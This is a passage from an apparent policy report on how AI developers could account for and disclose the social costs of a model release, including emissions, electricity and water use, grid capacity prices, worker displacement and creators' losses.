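where T is the emissions from training, N is the lifetime number of requests, and c is the emissions from answering one request.

All of these numbers are hard to determine. For the language model BLOOM, T is 24.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent if it covers only the active power of the processors during the final training run, and 123.8 tonnes if it also includes idle machines, shared infrastructure, hardware manufacture and the rest of the development project. N is a forecast, and Bashir and colleagues found that leading models had stayed in use for roughly 13 to 25 months.

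Their results for 100 million and 2.5 billion requests a day imply that at one billion, the volume in the example, training would account for roughly 14% of emissions per request if T covers only the final run, and roughly 45% if it also covers earlier experiments and other development work. Twelve months is a short life for a model, so the true shares would probably be higher. A developer that withdraws the model early has to spread the remaining training emissions over the requests the model actually served.

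Dividing training emissions by the number of requests can make them look negligible, since doubling the requests halves each one's share without reducing the total. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* therefore recommends reporting training separately. Separate reporting also helps when many companies adapt the same base model. If they all report its full training emissions, the same tonnes are counted once for each company, and if none does, they go unreported. Bashir and colleagues suggest three rules: the original trainer reports everything, the trainer publishes an amount of emissions to count for each download or request, or each deployer declares a fraction. The first is the easiest for a release disclosure, because the developer has the data and decides whether to release the model.

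### The developer's own costs

Private costs are easier to measure, but a developer can still choose what to leave out. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose accounting rules for laws that apply only to models above a certain development cost or amount of computing. They want developers to count the whole technical project, including data preparation and discarded versions. Developers could use reasonable estimates but would have to justify them in an itemised report that others can audit.

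Casper and colleagues' main example is DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct development costs of less than $6 million. They object that this figure left out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, a more powerful "teacher" model that supplied training material for V3.

*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* has a different rule for teacher models. It counts the emissions from producing the teacher's outputs toward the new model, but assigns the emissions from training the teacher to the teacher alone. It compares this to recycled aluminium, whose buyer counts the energy for reprocessing but not for the original smelting. The rule prevents double counting across products, whereas Casper and colleagues want to stop developers from moving expenses out of view. A disclosure can satisfy both aims by leaving the teacher's training out of the total and listing it in an accompanying note.

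Casper and colleagues exempt open models and datasets that the developer got free from others. But they suggest that regulators count resources the developer itself released openly in the six months or so before the project began. Otherwise, a developer could publish a half-finished model, download it again and report it as free. A developer can also lower its reported spending by replacing human-written data with machine-generated data, which is cheap but takes a lot of computing, so the report should state both the money spent and the computing used.

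A full-cost disclosure needs two changes to these rules. First, the rules leave out labour, operations and hardware purchases, so the developer has to add salaries, the cost of serving requests, and either the rent or the depreciation of its chips. Second, the developer has to count work done only to reduce risks to society. The rules exempt this work, which makes sense for a legal threshold because developers shouldn't face extra rules for doing more safety work. But in the example, the board has to weigh the cost of vetting defenders, among other costs, against the losses the staged plan prevents.

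Developers can also have an incentive to overstate costs. A developer that wants to release immediately may present six months of lost revenue as a cost of waiting. Some of that revenue would have paid for chips and electricity that the developer no longer needs, and some would have come from customers who now keep their money or spend it elsewhere. Society's loss from waiting is the value customers would have got from the model, minus the social cost of providing it.

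### Real losses, transfers and price effects

A real loss leaves society with less of something it values, such as working time, clean air or health, while a transfer moves money from one person to another. Many transfers happen through prices. Economists call these "pecuniary externalities" and usually leave them out of social cost because, as Pigou argued about canals and gasworks, somebody else gains what the loser loses.

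Suppose an employer replaces a worker who earns $60,000 a year with an AI service that costs $10,000, a price that covers all the resources it uses. She spends six months looking for work and then takes a job at $50,000 a year, so she earns $25,000 in the first year and is $35,000 worse off. Her employer saves $50,000. If her wages match the value of what she produces, society gains $15,000 overall.

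Her $35,000 loss has two parts. She would have lost $10,000 even if she had moved straight into the new job, and her employer's saving more than covers that. The other $25,000 is the value of the work she could have done during her six-month job search, and nobody gains it. A disclosure should count the $25,000 as a social cost, even though the change produces a net gain overall, and show the $10,000 as a transfer.

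Electricity bills can also include both transfers and external costs. If demand from data centres raises the price of electricity by one cent per kilowatt-hour, a household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year pays $100 more. If the power station's costs have not changed, that $100 is a transfer to its owner. But if the utility builds a power line for the data centre and charges households for it, the charge is an external cost, because it pays for steel and labour that the data centre made necessary.

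A rival's lost sales are the clearest example of a transfer. If customers leave for a better model, the rival loses profit, but its former customers are better off and the rival can use its chips for something else. The disclosure can leave this loss out of social cost unless the release also weakens competition enough to harm buyers later.

The usual treatment of price effects assumes that markets work well and that a dollar matters equally to everyone. A worker usually can't buy insurance against her skills losing their value, and $35,000 probably matters more to her than to her employer's shareholders. The employer could compensate her and still be better off, but nothing forces it to. She might want to know about the loss in advance so she can retrain, negotiate or ask for public support. A household might want to object to the utility's charges. Both have good reason to ask for a separate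 table of transfers that shows who gains and who loses but isn't counted in the social total.

Anyone preparing a disclosure needs to decide explicitly whether to count criminals' gains from theft. Money stolen in a cyberattack is a transfer to the criminal, but few people would want the criminal's gain to cancel the victim's loss. The $600 million in the example was calculated without subtracting the criminals' gains, and a disclosure that uses the same method should state this.

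### Time, place and double counting

The period a disclosure covers can favour one plan. In the example, the staged plan appears to save $400 million over twelve months, but part of that saving comes from delaying public use by six months. If the disclosure covers eighteen months, both plans include a full year of public access. Assuming the defenders' repairs still prevent a third of the losses, the staged plan then causes $400 million of harm and saves $200 million. The developer should report the figures for both periods.

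Counting costs over a year or eighteen months may be enough for a model the developer can switch off, but it is too short for one that anyone can download. As *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* explains, a developer can't effectively withdraw a model's weights once they are released. Emissions and any lasting loss of skills also need to be counted over a longer period, even for a model on the developer's own servers.

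People's losses should count regardless of where they live. A hospital attacked in another country suffers the same harm as one near the developer's headquarters. A worldwide total with a domestic subtotal would serve both the public and a national regulator whose legal duties cover only its own country. The standards that Ziosi and colleagues review also define affected people broadly. In one standard's example about self-driving cars, they include pedestrians, taxi unions and parking enforcers as well as users.

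People not yet born can't object to a release, so deciding how much weight to give later harm requires particular care. At a discount rate of 3% a year, $1 million of damage in fifty years counts as about $228,000 today, and at 1% about $608,000. The disclosure should also show the undiscounted damage and when it would occur.

Double counting is easiest to miss when money changes hands after the harm. If victims lose $100 million and the developer later repays them in full, the social cost is still $100 million, apart from legal fees and similar expenses. The repayment turns an external cost into a private one. An insurer's payment to a victim also shifts the loss without adding to it. Similarly, a disclosure that adds the government's lost income tax to a displaced worker's lost gross wage counts the tax twice, because the gross wage already includes it.

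## Measuring electricity, water, emissions and effects on bills

Electricity use is one of the easier effects of a release to forecast, because a developer can meter its own servers. The usual method is life-cycle assessment, which adds up the resources a product uses and the pollution it causes, from the mining of its raw materials to its disposal.

An assessment has four steps. The developer first chooses a unit of service, such as one answer of 400 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). It then sets a system boundary, which determines whether the estimate includes training, chip manufacture or the user's phone. Next, it measures or models the electricity, water and materials used within that boundary. Finally, it allocates the resources that several services share. For example, one chip processes many users' requests at once and spare machines stand by for all of them, so the developer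 has to divide their electricity use among the requests, usually equally.

### Google's and Mistral's figures

Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, measured the electricity used by the machines behind Google's Gemini app and divided it by the number of prompts. The median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh). The AI chips used 0.14 Wh of this, the processors and memory around them 0.06, idle reserve machines 0.02, and cooling and power conversion 0.02. Counting only the chips, and only in the most efficient data centres, lowered the figure to 0.10 Wh.

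The French developer Mistral AI published its own study, *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025), a month earlier. The study covers the model Mistral Large 2 and follows the international standards for life-cycle assessment.

| | Google | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of service | Median text prompt | One 400-token answer |
| Electricity | 0.24 Wh | Not published |
| Emissions (CO₂ equivalent) | 0.03 g | 1.14 g |
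| Water | 0.26 mL | 45 mL |
| Training | Left out | Reported separately |
| Emissions from electricity | Market-based | Location-based |
| Water boundary | Cooling at the data centre | Whole life cycle |

Mistral's reported emissions per answer are 38 times Google's, partly because the companies count clean power differently. A location-based figure uses the average emissions of the local grid. A market-based figure gives the company credit for the clean electricity it has contracted to buy, even if the grid around its data centre runs on gas. Google's location-based figure for 2024 was 345 grams per kilowatt-hour and its market-based figure was 94. Using the location-based figure raises the emissions of a Gemini prompt from about 0.03 to 0.09 grams, so Mistral's answer emits about 12 times as much. Differences in model size, length of answer and local grids may explain much of the remaining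 gap, but nobody outside Mistral can check this without its electricity figure.

The water figures differ even more. Google counts the water that evaporates while cooling its data centres. Mistral includes upstream effects, which should cover the water that chip factories and power stations use.

Google's choice of the median also makes its figure unsuitable for calculating total energy use, which a release disclosure needs. Elsworth and colleagues rank Google's models by average energy per prompt, find the model that served the middle prompt, and report that model's average. They chose this method, which is reasonable for describing a typical prompt, because a few very demanding prompts would distort the mean. If 90 prompts use 0.2 Wh each and ten use 5 Wh each, the median is 0.2 Wh and the mean is 0.68 Wh. Multiplying the median by 100 prompts gives 20 Wh, although the servers used 68 Wh.

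Google's figure excludes training. Mistral reports 20,400 tonnes of CO₂ equivalent under training, but describes this as the model's impact "after 18 months of usage", so it is unclear how much came from training alone. Mistral also acknowledges that it had to approximate the emissions from making the chips because no reliable inventory exists.

### Long agent tasks

Estimates of electricity use for ordinary chat have begun to agree. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collected 134 published estimates and adjusted them all to include servers, cooling and other building overhead. The 33 estimates for a short chat answer differed by a factor of 100, but the five for a default chatbot model or a typical large commercial service fell between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. Bahi's reference value is 0.34 Wh.

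An agent, which works through a task by calling the model repeatedly, uses far more electricity. Bahi estimates that one task delegated to a coding agent uses 150 Wh (range 60 to 290 Wh), about 440 times as much as a short answer. These are his least certain values. He multiplied usage from two people's logs by someone else's estimates of the energy per token, and no developer has published measurements for its own commercial agents.

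Much of the uncertainty is about how much energy the model uses on text it has already processed. An agent rereads its growing record of the task at every step, and the server can save work by caching the earlier results. One of the analyses behind Bahi's figure used a range of 1% to 25% for the energy a cached token takes relative to a fresh one. *Long Live the Librarian!* (2026) measured this for a small coding model and found about 4%. If large commercial models behave similarly, the true figure lies toward the lower end of Bahi's range, but results from one small model on one type of chip are weak evidence that they do.

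Energy figures also depend on the size of the model and on which hardware is measured. In *AgentStop* (2026), a small agent running on a consumer device used about 3 Wh on each coding task it failed, a fiftieth of Bahi's estimate. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) ran an agent on 50 coding tasks and found that measuring only the AI chips missed about 44% of the system's energy use.

A developer that expects customers to use its model for agent work therefore can't rely on a figure measured for chat. Before release, it has to run a sample of realistic tasks, meter the whole server, and forecast how many such tasks customers will request. The forecast should also allow for efficiency gains during the year, since Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy used by Google's median prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025.

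### From requests to a sum of money

In the hypothetical release, the public sends the model 365 billion requests in a year. If all of them are short chat answers at 0.34 Wh, the servers use 124 gigawatt-hours (GWh). At Google's location-based average of 345 grams per kilowatt-hour, that causes 42,800 tonnes of emissions. The average is an approximation, because plants with spare capacity meet the extra demand, and they may be dirtier or cleaner than average.

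Economists convert tonnes of carbon dioxide into dollars using the social cost of carbon, which is the damage done by one additional tonne. They run a model of the climate and the economy with and without the extra tonne. The extra warming causes extra damage in every later year, including lost harvests, deaths from heat and flooded property. They convert each year's damage to a present value and add the results.

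The result depends heavily on the discount rate because the damage lasts a long time. In 2023, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated the cost of a tonne emitted in 2020 at $190, or $120 with a higher discount rate and $340 with a lower one. The first Trump administration had used about $1 to $7, mainly because it counted only damage inside the United States and discounted future damage more heavily.

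The federal government no longer backs the figure. In January 2025, President Trump disbanded the federal working group on the social cost of carbon, withdrew its estimates, and told the EPA to consider dropping the calculation from permits and regulations. In May 2025, the White House budget office told agencies not to put a price on climate damage unless a law required it. Developers can still use the 2023 estimates in voluntary disclosures, and a change of government doesn't alter the damage that emissions cause.

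The table applies those estimates to two versions of the release. In the second, 1% of requests are agent tasks at 150 Wh.

| | Short answers only | 1% agent tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 124 GWh | 670 GWh |
| Emissions | 42,800 tonnes | 231,000 tonnes |
| Climate cost at $120 a tonne | $5.1 million | $28 million |
| Climate cost at $190 a tonne | $8.1 million | $44 million |
| Climate cost at $340 a tonne | $15 million | $79 million |

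In the second version, 1% of requests account for more than four-fifths of the electricity. Bahi's range of 60 to 290 Wh for an agent task gives a climate cost of $22 million to $77 million at $190 a tonne. The estimate depends about as much on the forecast of how people will use the model as on the price of carbon.

These figures don't subtract what rival models would have used and emitted for the same requests, and they leave out emissions from training and from making the hardware.

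The staged plan serves half as many public requests in the twelve months, so if all answers were short, it would cut the climate cost by about $4 million, not counting the defenders' own use. It is also expected to save $400 million in misuse losses if no rival releases a similar model. In that case, the climate cost is very unlikely to determine which plan is better, although the developer should still report it.

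### Air pollution, water and taxes

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted, but soot and nitrogen oxides do most harm to people downwind. Analysts estimate this local harm by tracing the pollutants from the power station or backup generator, modelling how they spread, and calculating how many illnesses and deaths they cause. They then put a money value on those cases.

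*Health-Informed Computing* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2024; originally titled *The Unpaid Toll*) projects a health cost of more than $20 billion a year from all US data centres by 2028. The paper describes the national effect as modest, but the cost per household in the worst-affected counties could be about seven times the average.

A projection cited by Bahi has US data centres using 325 to 580 billion kilowatt-hours in 2028. Dividing $20 billion by those amounts gives a rough health cost of 3 to 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $4 million to $8 million for the hypothetical release with short answers only. That is close to the climate cost, and a disclosure that reported only carbon would omit it. The real amount depends on which data centres serve the requests. Temporary gas turbines at one US AI data centre created a pollution hotspot across state lines, according to *Temporary gas turbines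 powering a US AI data center* (2026).

Using rented data centres still causes emissions. According to ServerNews' *Конец ESG-эпохи?* (2026), a Russian summary of a Bloomberg investigation, SpaceX's Colossus data centres run on gas turbines, some of which lack emissions permits, and Anthropic pays billions of dollars for access to the data centres. A company in Anthropic's position should ask the owner which generators will run, how often, and who lives nearby.

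Water use also has to be reported by location. The 365 billion requests would evaporate about 95 million litres of water at Google's rate and consume 16 billion litres at Mistral's, but neither total shows whether the water comes from a wet region or a drought-stricken one. An annual average can also hide the strain on public water systems, which must cope with the hottest day of the year. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026) examines this strain. Google promises that new data centres in places with high water stress will use air cooling in normal operation. Air cooling saves water but tends to use more electricity, so the disclosure needs both figures.

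Many US states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax. The exemption moves money from the public budget to the company without itself using up resources, so it belongs in the table of transfers. If the data centre would have been built in the same place without the exemption, the public has given up the whole amount and got nothing in return. If the exemption attracted the data centre, the state should subtract the other taxes it collects as a result from the loss.

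### Capacity costs in the PJM region

PJM runs the largest US electricity grid, which serves about 67 million people in 13 states and the District of Columbia. Besides buying electricity, it pays power plants to be available when demand peaks. It normally sets this price in an auction three years ahead, based on a forecast of demand. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for New Jersey's utility regulator, shows that the price rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day for 2024/25 to $269.92 for 2025/26. It has been above $320 in every auction since.

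PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, attributes much of this to data centres. In July 2026, its president, Joseph Bowring, told the trade publication Utility Dive that they were responsible for $6.3 billion, or 38%, of the $16.4 billion in charges from that month's auction. Their share over the last four auctions was $29.4 billion, or 46%.

The monitor compares the actual auction with one without the data-centre demand. For example, suppose existing customers need 100 megawatts and the price is $100 per megawatt per day, for a daily total of $10,000. A data centre then asks for another 10 megawatts, which raises the price to $150 for everyone and the total to $16,500. The data centre is responsible for the whole $6,500 increase but pays $1,500 of it. The other $5,000 comes from existing customers and goes to the owners of power plants, mostly as a transfer.

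The monitor's totals therefore overstate what other customers pay if the data centres are built and pay their share. Utility Dive reported that $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion attributed to data centres in the December 2025 auction was for ones not yet built. If they never open, other customers will pay for capacity that nobody needed.

The percentages also do not apply to household bills. PJM (2026) points out that the $16.4 billion is not the total cost to customers, because some utilities own their plants or have bought capacity under separate contracts. Capacity made up only about 16% of PJM's wholesale power costs in 2025, according to Utility Dive. The monitor put the data centres' share of all wholesale costs at 9% for the first part of 2026, as Howland (2026) reported in *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs*.

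In *Full of Cold Air*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) instead blame higher bills mainly on the design of PJM's auction. They rebuilt PJM's planning model and estimate that its errors cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells energy models, so an independent check would be useful. Lahvis and colleagues call data centres the main cause of the current risk of shortages, but they also say that slow permits and scarce equipment keep new plants from being built.

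These explanations are largely compatible. Demand raises the price so sharply because supply can't respond, so either lower demand or more responsive supply would bring the price down. The savings overlap, so the monitor's $29.4 billion can't be added to SemiAnalysis's $12 billion. The monitor's question is more useful for a cost disclosure because a developer can change its own demand but not PJM's rules.

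The dispute now concerns the next auction, which the monitor and state ratepayer advocates asked PJM in November 2026 to postpone until data centres were out of the demand forecast, according to Howland's *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (2026). Phillips's *Maryland Wants PJM's December Auction Delayed Over Data Center Costs*, an opinion newsletter, reports that the monitor expected the auction to add another $5 billion to $10 billion to the bill. PJM's board agreed that data centres were a root cause of the shortage but refused the delay, arguing that buying less capacity would make the grid less reliable and that a price cap already protected consumers.

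If it gives only short answers, the hypothetical model draws about 14 megawatts on average. July's auction reached its price cap and still fell 6,831 megawatts short, so another 14 megawatts could not have raised the price. The shortage would have grown slightly, and other customers' bills would have stayed about the same. The developer could therefore truthfully report almost no effect on bills, even though data centres together added billions to them. As with misuse, the developer should publish the total for the whole class beside its own contribution.

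### What the pledges commit companies to

On 4 March 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other data-centre companies signed the voluntary Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House, promising to protect consumers from price rises caused by the companies' energy and infrastructure needs. Several utilities have also signed it. Howland's *DOE Presses PJM On Ratepayer Protections From Large Load Costs* (2026) reports that the Department of Energy interprets the pledge to mean that large electricity users must fund the power plants and related infrastructure their projects require.

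Paying for infrastructure and protecting consumers from higher prices are different promises. In the example of the 10-megawatt data centre, the company pays for all the capacity it uses, but existing customers still pay $5,000 a day more. Bowring says companies can't keep the pledge under PJM's current rules, because everyone buys in the same auction. He wants data centres to contract for their own generation or buy capacity in a separate auction.

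The pledge already faces a test in PJM's plan to make up for the shortage with a special purchase of about 6.8 gigawatts of new capacity. The Energy News Beat's *Who Pays for the Data Center's Power Plant?* reports that the original plan would have spread the cost across all customers in each zone, and calculates that cost at no more than $1.38 billion a year. In September, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission found that this division of costs might be unjust and unreasonable, and put the plan on hold. The Department of Energy backed the commission and cited the pledge. PJM said it would file a revised plan by 29 October.

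Even if a company kept the pledge fully, other people would still bear part of the resource cost. As the department describes it, the pledge concerns the cost of electricity and the grid, and doesn't oblige anyone to pay for asthma near a gas turbine or for climate damage. A developer that relies on the pledge in a disclosure should name the contract or tariff under which it will pay, and report the costs that this payment won't cover.

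### What AI developers publish about emissions

UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an AI Environmental Transparency Initiative on 23 June 2026. He asked AI companies to measure and disclose their carbon pollution, water use and land use, and to run their facilities on renewable electricity by 2030. "No more hidden costs," he said. AP's report on the proposal, *AI Companies Should Release Environmental Impact, Commit to Clean Energy* (2026), mentions earlier clean-energy promises by Amazon and Google but includes no company's response.

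As of August 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published its greenhouse gas emissions or a sustainability report, according to ServerNews. OpenAI's best-known figure comes from Sam Altman, who said in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 Wh of electricity and about 0.3 millilitres of water. Elsworth and colleagues object that he gave no method or measurement boundary. The number is plausible, since it matches Bahi's reference value, but nobody can tell whether it includes idle machines or cooling.

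California may force both companies to publish more. Its law SB 253 requires companies that do business in the state and have annual revenue above $1 billion to report their emissions, including those outside California. Anthropic is using the carbon-accounting platform Watershed to prepare, and OpenAI is collecting information from its data-centre partners. The law starts with a company's direct emissions (Scope 1) and those from the electricity it buys (Scope 2). Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of their computing from companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, so they may classify most of their emissions as Scope 3. ServerNews expects Scope 3 reporting to become mandatory only in 2027.

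A companion law, SB 261, requires companies to report the financial risks that climate change poses to them, rather than the harm they cause. A federal appeals court blocked its enforcement in November 2025. The SEC has abandoned its own climate disclosure requirements, according to Vedomosti's *Bloomberg* (2026), another summary of the Bloomberg investigation.

SB 253 will produce annual emissions totals for whole companies, so the emissions of a particular model will be hard to identify. The European Union's AI Act is closer to what a release disclosure needs because it requires developers of general-purpose models to document each model's energy consumption, as The Decoder explains. A developer that sells in Europe should therefore already have part of the calculation on file, even if it has never published it.

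## Estimating costs to workers, creators and public information

A developer cannot directly measure how many jobs and commissions other people will lose because of a release, or how many hours they will spend checking information. It has to estimate these from research on earlier losses and from assumptions about how customers will use the new model.

### What a lost job costs

To estimate the cost to workers, the developer multiplies the number of people the release puts out of work by the earnings each will lose over the rest of their working life. It then adds the effects on health and public budgets.

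The earnings figure can come from *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011), which uses US Social Security records to compare men who lost their jobs with similar men who kept theirs. Those who lost their jobs were aged 50 or under, had spent at least three years with an employer of 50 or more people, and left when it shrank by at least 30%. The paper adds up the difference in earnings over 20 years, discounted at 5% a year. The loss averaged 1.4 years of previous pay for men who lost their jobs when national unemployment was below 6%, and 2.8 years when it was above 8%. Across all the years studied, the average loss was 1.7 years of pay for men and 1.5 for women.

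Workers who lose their jobs lose earnings mostly because their later jobs pay less or have shorter hours. Men who lost their jobs while the economy was growing earned about 25% less than the comparison group in the first year and were still earning about 10% less ten to twenty years later.

Suppose the hypothetical release displaces 10,000 workers who each earn $60,000 a year. If each loses 1.4 years of pay, their combined loss is 10,000 × $60,000 × 1.4 = $840 million.

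| Workers displaced | Loss at 1.4 years' pay | Loss at 2.8 years' pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $84 million | $168 million |
| 10,000 | $840 million | $1.68 billion |
| 100,000 | $8.4 billion | $16.8 billion |

These sums are the workers' losses, and part of them is a transfer to employers and their customers rather than a social cost. The 5% discount rate is also higher than the roughly 2% used for the EPA's central climate figure, so a disclosure that used both rates would discount workers' future losses more heavily than future climate damage.

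The estimated loss falls by about a quarter if the comparison group includes men who left their employers for other reasons. But the loss could be larger for workers displaced by AI, which Faivre and Cen expect to make changing jobs harder.

### Health, families and public budgets

Davis and von Wachter cite research on men who lost stable jobs in Pennsylvania in the early 1980s. The men's death rates initially rose by up to 100%, and the pattern implies a loss of 1 to 1.5 years of life expectancy. Davis and von Wachter treat this as a very bad case, because the recession there was unusually deep. If the effect of the release were a tenth as large, 10,000 displaced workers would together lose 1,000 to 1,500 years of life. At an assumed $200,000 per year of life, that would add $200 million to $300 million to the $840 million. The disclosure should also report the number of years lost, since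 many readers will dispute the dollar value.

Children bear some of the cost of a parent's job loss. Scholars Strategy Network's *The Human Downsides of Job Loss in Good Times and Bad* describes a Canadian study of children whose fathers lost a job when the children were 11 to 14. As young adults, they earned 9% less than their peers. The same summary notes that displaced workers with chronic illnesses go to the doctor less and spend less on medicine, so lower health spending after a layoff may reflect harm rather than savings.

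Most of the cost to public budgets doesn't add to the total. US workers and employers each pay 7.65% of most wages in payroll taxes, or about $64 million each on $840 million of lost earnings. The worker's half, like income tax, is already counted in those earnings. The employer's half is a loss to the government and a saving to the employer, so it belongs in the table of transfers, along with unemployment benefits. Retraining is an additional cost, because it uses teachers' and workers' time.

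### How many jobs a release displaces

The calculation is uncertain mainly because the number of displaced workers could be zero or 100,000. Researchers have estimated the average loss per worker to within a factor of about three.

The most closely watched evidence is *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses US payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. The August 2026 update finds no general displacement of workers. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment grew by about 6% across the sample and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

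Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. If each group had started with 100 young workers, the exposed group would now have 89 and the other 110, so the exposed group is about 19% smaller than if it had kept pace. Older workers show no comparable gap.

The gap comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs, so the $840 million estimate fits it poorly. Davis and von Wachter measured losses among established workers who lost a job, while the people in the payroll data are mostly missing out on a first one. Research on people who start their careers in a recession would be a closer match. A developer that expects its customers to stop hiring juniors should count those lost jobs as well as dismissals, using a separate loss figure for them.

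Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. The cause is harder to identify because exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic. Since the peak in mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations has fallen by about 30 percentage points relative to the least exposed. About 13 of those points reversed the boom. The other 17 or so came after the two groups had returned to their earlier relative position, so they are hard to explain as a return to normal.

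Another difficulty is that allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the estimated effect for the most exposed fifth, from 18 points to 9. Something else may have hurt graduate jobs, or AI may do the kind of work people learn at university. A large national survey by the government also showed a gap of only 2 points between 2022 and 2024, which could be chance, compared with 13 in the payroll sample.

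Iscenko and Millet (2026) reject AI as the cause, and their work drew attention to rising interest rates as an alternative explanation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that accounting for how sensitive occupations are to interest rates barely changed their result, although their measure of sensitivity predates 2020.

Remote work is a stronger rival explanation for the fall in junior hiring. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in four countries. Analysed separately, exposure to AI and suitability for remote work each predict a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of hires by 2025, but the same occupations tend to score high on both. When Lambert and Schindler analysed the two together, the remote-work effect remained, while the AI effect shrank sharply and was often undetectable. They suggest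 that juniors are harder to supervise and learn more slowly when people work from home. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that junior hiring began to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released, which offers some support for the remote-work explanation.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated this analysis as closely as they could on their payroll data and found that AI exposure still predicted the decline. The two teams use different records and define "junior" differently, so the dispute remains open. Remote work may also have helped firms adopt AI, in which case the two explanations overlap.

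Results from other countries are just as mixed. *Après ChatGPT, moins d'embauches pour les juniors, quels risques pour l'avenir* (Bertheau, 2026) reports that permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 in France fell by 28.3% in the occupations most exposed to AI and 7.5% in the least exposed. But *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues) found no significant difference in total employment between French firms that use AI intensively and other firms. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) reports that full-time employment fell by 14% among Germans aged 20 to 24 in highly exposed occupations, but also cites an EU-wide analysis that found no disproportionate effect on the young. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* reports that hiring of young people in Canada fell more in occupations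 with low exposure (from 4% to 3.3%) than in those most open to replacement by AI (from 3.2% to 3%).

A developer therefore shouldn't present the 19% gap as the effect of AI, let alone of one model. Studies that find no general displacement also don't show that a release would harm no workers. The United States has roughly 160 million jobs, so a loss of 10,000 would be about 0.006% of the total, too small to detect in national statistics even afterwards.

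### What one developer can know in advance

Developers have their own usage records, which labour economists lack. Anthropic's Economic Index matches requests to its Claude models with the tasks that make up each occupation. It also classifies the use as automation, where the model does the task, or augmentation, where it helps a person do it. The distinction seems to matter, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that occupations with more automation had lost more young workers, by about 10% for each standard deviation of automation. They found no such pattern for augmentation.

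The Index is limited as a forecasting tool because it describes how people used earlier models and relies on Claude to classify that use. It also does not record whether customers who automated a task then dismissed anyone, kept the same staff, or took on more work because the work had become cheaper.

A developer can still use such data to build a range of estimates. It first tests whether the new model can complete tasks that the old one could only assist with. Suppose 2 million people work in occupations where the new model can complete many of these tasks. If the employers of 5% of them adopt the model within a year and cut 10% of those jobs, the release displaces 2 million × 5% × 10% = 10,000 workers. If adoption ranges from 1% to 10% and cuts range from zero to 20%, the estimate ranges from zero to 40,000 workers, or up to $3.4 billion in lost earnings.

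A developer can check its estimate of job losses against its own sales forecasts. If it expects customers to save $600 million a year on payroll by using the model, it is assuming the loss of 10,000 jobs at $60,000 each. It would struggle to justify showing investors that forecast while telling the public that job losses can't be estimated. Large customers could also report, in confidence, whether they plan to cut staff or stop hiring.

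As with misuse, the developer should publish both the total number of workers displaced by all similar models and the number its own model adds. The staged plan would roughly halve the number displaced in the first twelve months, mainly by postponing job losses, though the delay may give people time to retrain.

### Creators' losses and legal settlements

Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. The settlement compensates them for the piracy and does not measure what AI costs creators, even though the figure is large, public and comes from real negotiations.

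The settlement reflected Anthropic's legal risk from the way it had obtained books. The court had already held that training on books was fair use, which US copyright law permits without payment. The law also lets courts award damages within a fixed range for each infringed work without proof of lost sales. The sum therefore depended on the number of books and the strength of the claims, not on how much income authors would lose to machine-written text.

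An advance estimate of creators' losses compares their future income with and without the release. For example, if businesses paid illustrators $2 billion a year for commissioned work and the new model diverted 3% of it, illustrators would lose $60 million a year, even if the developer had the right to use all the images it trained on. Conversely, a novelist whose pirated book is covered by a copyright settlement gets paid even if her sales never fall.

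The two figures also belong in different categories. A settlement the developer has already paid over training data is a past private cost, which delaying the release can't recover. The illustrators' lost fees are a future cost to outsiders. Much of that loss is a transfer to their clients, who get pictures for less. Society loses more if illustrators give up and works that people would have valued are never made. Faivre and Cen include this long-term effect among the harms.

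Creators' losses are probably harder to trace than electricity or water use, because they are spread over many people and nobody knows how much a particular work contributes to a model. Licence fees provide some evidence, since they show what rights holders accept voluntarily, but a large publisher can negotiate a licence far more easily than a freelance illustrator can. A developer can usually do no more than estimate a range of losses for a few markets with known fees, and disclose its data sources and what it paid for them.

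### False information, dependence and lost skills

Companies rarely mention harm to public information in their securities filings, and market prices don't reflect it either. The customer pays for the text, but the people who later read it, doubt it or correct it take no part in the sale. *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026) gives an example of such harm from a website that tracks unsolved mathematical problems. Tao, a mathematician, helped start a well-intentioned effort to use AI research tools to report which problems already had solutions in the literature. The tools then began to treat those reports as authoritative, which made it harder to find anything new.

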